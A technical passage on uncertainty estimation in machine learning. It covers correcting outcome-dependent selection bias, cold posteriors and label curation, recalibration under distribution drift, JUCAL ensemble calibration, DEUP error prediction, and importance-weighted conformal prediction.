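If selection depends on the outcome, inputs from deployment aren't enough to correct the bias. Suppose 20% of people have a condition, and a registry records all of them but only half of everyone else. Out of every 100 people, it records 20 with the condition and 40 without, so about 33% of the people in the registry have the condition. With 10,000 records, a posterior that treats them as a random sample has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, and its mean is about 28 standard deviations above the true rate of 20%. The members of a deep ensemble would also estimate about 33%, with almost no variation between them.

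Let $q$ be the share with the condition among the records, $\theta$ the share in the population, and $s$ the recording rate for people without the condition. Then

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=s\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q=\tfrac13$ and $s=\tfrac12$, the odds are 1 to 4, which restores the 20%. The posterior is now centered on the right value, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If recording depends only on the outcome, a classifier can be corrected by adding $\log s$, here −0.69, to the log-odds of every prediction. Alternatively, each record can be weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that every record without the condition counts twice. *Stratified Learning* (2021) credits this approach to Zadrozny (2004).

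Now suppose the registry's staff know only that the rate lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The true share could then be anywhere from 13% to 29%. More records wouldn't narrow this range, because they help estimate $q$ more precisely but can't separate $\theta$ from $s$. A Bayesian can treat $s$ as another unknown with its own prior. With uniform priors on $\theta$ and on the allowed range of $s$, the posterior's standard deviation levels off at about 4.3 percentage points as records accumulate. A random sample of 100 people would give a slightly smaller standard deviation of 4.0 points.

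An ensemble can produce the same range if its members are given different rates. Six members given rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would predict 13.0%, 16.7%, 20.0%, 23.1%, 25.9% and 28.6%. Different random starts alone would not produce this disagreement. Both approaches depend on the assumed range of rates. If the rate were really 0.1, records showing 33% would imply a true share of 4.8%, well below the range from either approach.

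### Curated labels and cold posteriors

People who build image datasets often discard pictures whose label is unclear. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, uses this kind of selection to explain a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks. Their predictions often improve if one sharpens the posterior to

$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

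with a "temperature" $T$ below 1. Such a posterior is called cold. If the prior, the likelihood and the inference were all correct, $T=1$ should be best. The adjustment is also the reverse of the common repair for misspecification, which widens the posterior.

In Aitchison's model, $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose label $y$ is

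$$p(y\mid x,w)^S,$$

but the standard likelihood uses $p(y\mid x,w)$, as if only one person had labelled the image. It therefore gives each image too little influence, which leaves the posterior too uncertain. Raising the likelihood to the power $S$ corrects this and amounts to a temperature of about $1/S$. The match is only approximate, because the full likelihood also has a term for the discarded images, which are usually lost.

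The most direct test used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each picture of a galaxy. Aitchison compared 12,500 randomly chosen galaxies with a curated set of the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature improved the error rate and log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated set, but only by about 20% on the random one. In a second test, the benefit of a cold posterior on CIFAR-10 images almost disappeared when the network trained on about 50 labels per image instead of one. This is weaker evidence for the curation explanation, because 50 labels strengthen the likelihood regardless of why it was too weak. Aitchison acknowledges that using many labels is very similar to lowering the temperature.

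Data augmentation is the main rival explanation. It means training on randomly altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones. With $K$ possible alterations $t_1,\dots,t_K$, the usual samplers approach the distribution

$$p(w)\prod_{i}\prod_{j=1}^{K}p\big(y_i\mid t_j(x_i),w\big)^{1/K},$$

as Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) show in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*. Each copy counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. That is right if the copies are identical, but too little if they provide new information. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) similarly finds that augmentation strengthens the effect when the copies are more informative about the true process.

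Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the standard likelihood assumes too much label noise. If every set of probabilities over 100 classes is equally plausible beforehand, seeing one label raises the expected probability of that class to just 2%. Applying a temperature of 0.01 to the likelihood raises it to 50.5%. They instead changed the prior to favour confident predictions on the training images. With that prior, lowering the temperature did not significantly improve results further on CIFAR-10, even with augmentation.

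In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) separately tested several explanations for why cold posteriors help. Without augmentation, they found no benefit on CIFAR-10 or on a dataset of house numbers. Both datasets had been curated, so this counts against curation as the main cause there. Cold posteriors did help when they added augmentation alone, and also when they trained on a small random subset of the house numbers. The prior has more influence when data are scarce, so the subset result points to a poor prior. They also simulated curation by using copies of a trained network to label the data. A cold posterior then helped only if they curated the test set as well.

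The strength of the cold posterior effect also depends on the approximation method. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found a strong effect with mean-field variational inference even without data augmentation, but a much weaker one with ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space. Replacing the Gaussian prior with heavier-tailed ones made little difference. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes that the effect has several causes, which all seem to involve underfitting or overestimating label noise. That seems the best reading of the evidence, and it means that a low optimal temperature doesn't prove that anyone curated the data.

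Curation can make a tuned temperature misleading. Suppose that 70% of people would call a certain kind of image a cat and 30% a dog, and that curation keeps only images on which three labellers agree. All three say "cat" 34.3% of the time and "dog" 2.7% of the time, so 93% of the images kept are labelled "cat". A model that predicts 93% is calibrated on a curated test set but overconfident in deployment, which includes the ambiguous images that curation removed. Tuning the temperature on curated validation data would not reveal this overconfidence.

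Sharpening the posterior doesn't change an ordinary deep ensemble, because its members are MAP solutions and multiplying the whole log posterior by $1/T$ doesn't move its maximum. Raising only the likelihood to the power $S$ does move the solutions, and has the same effect as dividing the weight decay by $S$. People who tune weight decay on validation data may therefore already be making this correction without knowing it.

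### Recalibration for drifting data

Temperature scaling fails under shift partly because the validation set contains no shifted data. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add some artificially:

1. Add random noise to copies of the validation images at ten levels, chosen so that accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal value to chance.
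2. Fit the recalibration method on all of these copies together.
3. Apply it unchanged in deployment.

They tried this with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a fitted probability that never decreases as the score rises. The test images had undergone other changes, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and blur and fog for ImageNet. These are some of the average ECEs:

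| Network | No recalibration | Temperature, ordinary validation | Temperature, noisy validation | Isotonic, ordinary validation | Isotonic, noisy validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |

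Fitting on the noisy validation set improved isotonic regression in every case, but it doubled the error of temperature scaling with VGG19 on ImageNet. Tomani and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as general. On unshifted ImageNet images, temperature scaling fitted this way was about as badly calibrated as no recalibration, while isotonic regression stayed competitive. Calibration improved for every method on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

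A rule that uses only the score must correct shifted and unshifted inputs with the same score by the same amount. In the earlier example, predictions with a score of 96% were right 90% of the time before the shift and 75% of the time after it. If both kinds of input are equally common in the validation set, the rule changes 96% to 82.5% for both, which is too low for unshifted inputs and too high for shifted ones. Isotonic regression probably does better because shifted images tend to have lower scores, and it can correct low scores more than high ones.

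The experiments used single networks, but the method needs only final probabilities, so it would also work on the averaged predictions of an ensemble or posterior. It requires a guess about how the data will drift, but no deployment data. Added noise may approximate the effect of a new camera, but it can't reproduce the bias from a registry that leaves out half of the healthy people.

### Separate scaling of the two uncertainties

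Ordinary temperature scaling of an ensemble adjusts the averaged prediction, so it can't raise epistemic uncertainty while lowering aleatoric uncertainty. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead. Let $f_m(x)$ be member $m$'s scores before they become probabilities, and $\bar f(x)$ their average. The prediction is

$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2\,f_m(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

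The constant $c_1$ acts as a temperature for each member, and $c_2$ scales the members' distances from their average. Both are chosen to maximise the log-likelihood on a validation set.

Suppose two ensemble members give log-odds of 1.9 and 2.1 for a familiar input, and 1 and 3 for an unfamiliar one. The averaged probabilities are close, at 88% and 84%. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, the familiar input's log-odds become 1.7 and 2.3, and its averaged probability stays at 88%. The unfamiliar input's log-odds become −1 and 5, and its averaged probability drops to 63%. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction could also lower the unfamiliar input to 63%, but it would lower the familiar one to about 65%.

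On 12 text classification datasets, JUCAL improved the average log-likelihood by up to 15% over earlier calibration methods. Five-member ensembles calibrated with JUCAL often beat temperature-scaled ensembles of 50. Heiss and colleagues note that the method extends easily to Bayesian networks, since posterior samples also supply a list of scores.

These tests split the data at random, so they don't show how the method performs under distribution shift. The best $c_2$ for validation data may be wrong for deployment, where disagreement could understate the error by a different factor. If every member relies on the same shortcut, $f_m$ equals $\bar f$ and changing $c_2$ has no effect.

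### Predicting the error directly

A shared error can still show up when someone compares predictions with new labels. Lahlou and colleagues build their method, DEUP, on this:

1. Record the model's loss on labelled examples that it didn't train on.
2. Train a second model, $e(x)$, to predict that loss. Its inputs can include an estimate of how common $x$ was in training and the variance of an ensemble or posterior at $x$.
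3. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the noise, which leaves $u(x)=e(x)-a(x)$ as the epistemic uncertainty. Without such an estimate, $e(x)$ serves as an upper bound.

The method works with any predictor, including an ensemble or a Bayesian network. Its weak point is the choice of examples in the first step. A second model trained on errors at held-out points between 0 and 1 can't learn how far off the straight line is at $x=2$. It could learn this from labels around $x=2$, but those labels could also be used to refit the line.

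DEUP is more useful when labels arrive one at a time, as in drug discovery, where chemists choose the next experiment partly by how uncertain its predicted outcome is. Each new result is used to test the current model before being added to the training set. Where no new labels are available, Lahlou and colleagues simulate them by leaving whole classes out of training and recording the model's errors on those classes.

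"DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" tests its method on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and then shown house numbers, where the correct response was to reject every class. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for Monte Carlo dropout. DEUP and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.933 for telling the two datasets apart. When predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, the ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while DEUP's error estimates were about the right size.

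### Conformal prediction with weights

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels, or an interval, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability such as 90%. It uses labelled calibration examples held out from training. Each example gets a score for how badly the model fits it, for instance one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. For 90% coverage, the set for a new input includes every label whose score is no higher than roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. This works even if the model is misspecified, because the score of a new example from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

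Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), whose work *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* cites among several extensions of this kind, restore the guarantee with importance weights. For a new input $x$, calibration example $i$ gets the share

$$m_i=\frac{r(x_i)}{\sum_j r(x_j)+r(x)}$$

and the remaining share, $r(x)/\big(\sum_j r(x_j)+r(x)\big)$, goes to an infinitely bad score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to 90%.

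Suppose there are 999 calibration examples, each with weight 1. If a new input also has weight 1, the threshold lies at about the 90th percentile. If its weight is 50, the threshold rises to about the 95th percentile, so the set grows. If its weight is 200, the infinite score holds 17% of the total weight, so no finite threshold reaches 90% and the set has to include every label. The straight line would likewise get an infinitely wide interval at $x=2$, where its posterior had a standard deviation of 0.005.

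The scores can come from an ensemble or a posterior, and a better model gives smaller prediction sets. The coverage guarantee requires accurate weights and an unchanged $p(y\mid x)$, so it doesn't apply when labels are biased or selection depends on the outcome. It is also an average over all deployment inputs, so coverage can be 90% overall but 92% for a majority group and 52% for a group that makes up 5% of patients.
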